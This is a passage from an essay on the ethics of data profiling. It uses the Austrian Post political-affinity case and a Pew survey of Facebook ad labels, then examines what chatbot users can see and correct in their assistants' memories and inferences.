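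Taylor also bases his argument on damage. Rima Basu (2019), in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that a belief can itself wrong somebody. If a waiter assumes from statistics that a Black customer will tip badly, he wrongs her even if the statistics are right and she does tip badly. The lawyer could say that Austrian Post similarly treated him as just an example of his age and postcode. But probably nobody at the company believed anything about him in particular, because an algorithm filled in his entry along with millions of others.

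This supports the reply that a label nobody sees or uses harms no one. The company sold nothing about him, and he received no leaflet. If it had deleted his record the day before it answered him, he would never have been offended.

The reply is right about harm, but someone can wrong a person without harming him. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Arthur Ripstein (2006) imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You lose nothing, yet the stranger had no right to be there. Austrian Post took a similar liberty when it assigned the lawyer a political affinity. It was also luck that the company didn't sell his rating, as it did with people who hadn't joined a particular register. He had joined for reasons unrelated to political profiling.

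Before anyone saw the rating, Austrian Post had wronged the man by profiling him without his permission. It would have wronged him in the same way if it had correctly rated his affinity for the Greens as "high". The error began to matter separately when he read the rating, and it would have mattered more if a party or an employer had read it. So if nobody sees or uses a label, the fact that it is false seems to add little to the wrong.

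### When Facebook users saw their labels

The lawyer's reaction may not be typical. Paul Hitlin and Lee Rainie's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), a study for the Pew Research Center, surveyed 963 American adults who used Facebook. In the autumn of 2018, the researchers directed them to the page where Facebook listed the interests and traits it had assigned them for advertising, and 74% hadn't known the list existed.

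After seeing the list Facebook had made of their interests, 59% of users said it was at least somewhat accurate, and 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. But 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made the list, so at least 24% were uncomfortable with a list they hadn't called inaccurate. This fits the worry about company profiles among the twenty people in the chatbot study.

Facebook had given 51% of the users surveyed a political label. About 27% of those labeled said it described them poorly, or roughly 14% of all the users surveyed. The rate is lower than in the invented example of the lawyer's group, perhaps because Facebook could use people's activity on the site rather than only their age and address. It may also understate how often the labels were wrong, because people tend to accept plausible descriptions of themselves, and almost anyone would accept "moderate".

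The survey is historical evidence about one company's advertising page. It measured how people felt when researchers asked them to look at it, and feeling uncomfortable is very different from suing. But it does show that most people can't object to a label on their own, because they don't know they have one.

### What chatbot users can see and change

Chatbot users can see some of what the systems remember about them more easily than people could see Austrian Post's ratings. Since 2024, ChatGPT has kept a list of saved memories that users can read and delete one by one. In April 2025, OpenAI also let it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Users can switch this off, but they don't get a complete list of what it takes from them. Later that year, Anthropic gave Claude a memory summary that users can read and edit. Both companies also offer temporary or incognito chats that stay out of memory.

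These controls cover what the system has written down, which may be only part of what it infers. A memory might record that the historian is writing a book about nineteenth-century letters. When she asks for ideas for a free weekend, the model can infer from that memory and her old chats that she would prefer a museum to a river walk. If it works this out afresh each time, there is no stored score for nature that she can delete. The OGH came close to this problem when it distinguished the lawyer's rating from the ordinary facts behind it, such as his address and sex. It left open whether a company may process such facts to guess somebody's politics.

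European users can also make the kind of access request that revealed the lawyer's rating, and it covers any inferences a company has stored about them. The company may reply with a file of several hundred conversations, and the user would have to search it for the inferences herself.

For a chatbot that acts as an assistant, correcting a memory is often more useful than deleting it. If the historian deletes the memory that she isn't interested in nature but keeps her chats, the model may reach the same conclusion again. If she adds that she cares about nature but rarely does anything about it, the model can weigh her statement against the chats. She has more reason to tell her assistant this than the lawyer had to tell Austrian Post how he voted, as long as the assistant's maker doesn't also sell advertising.
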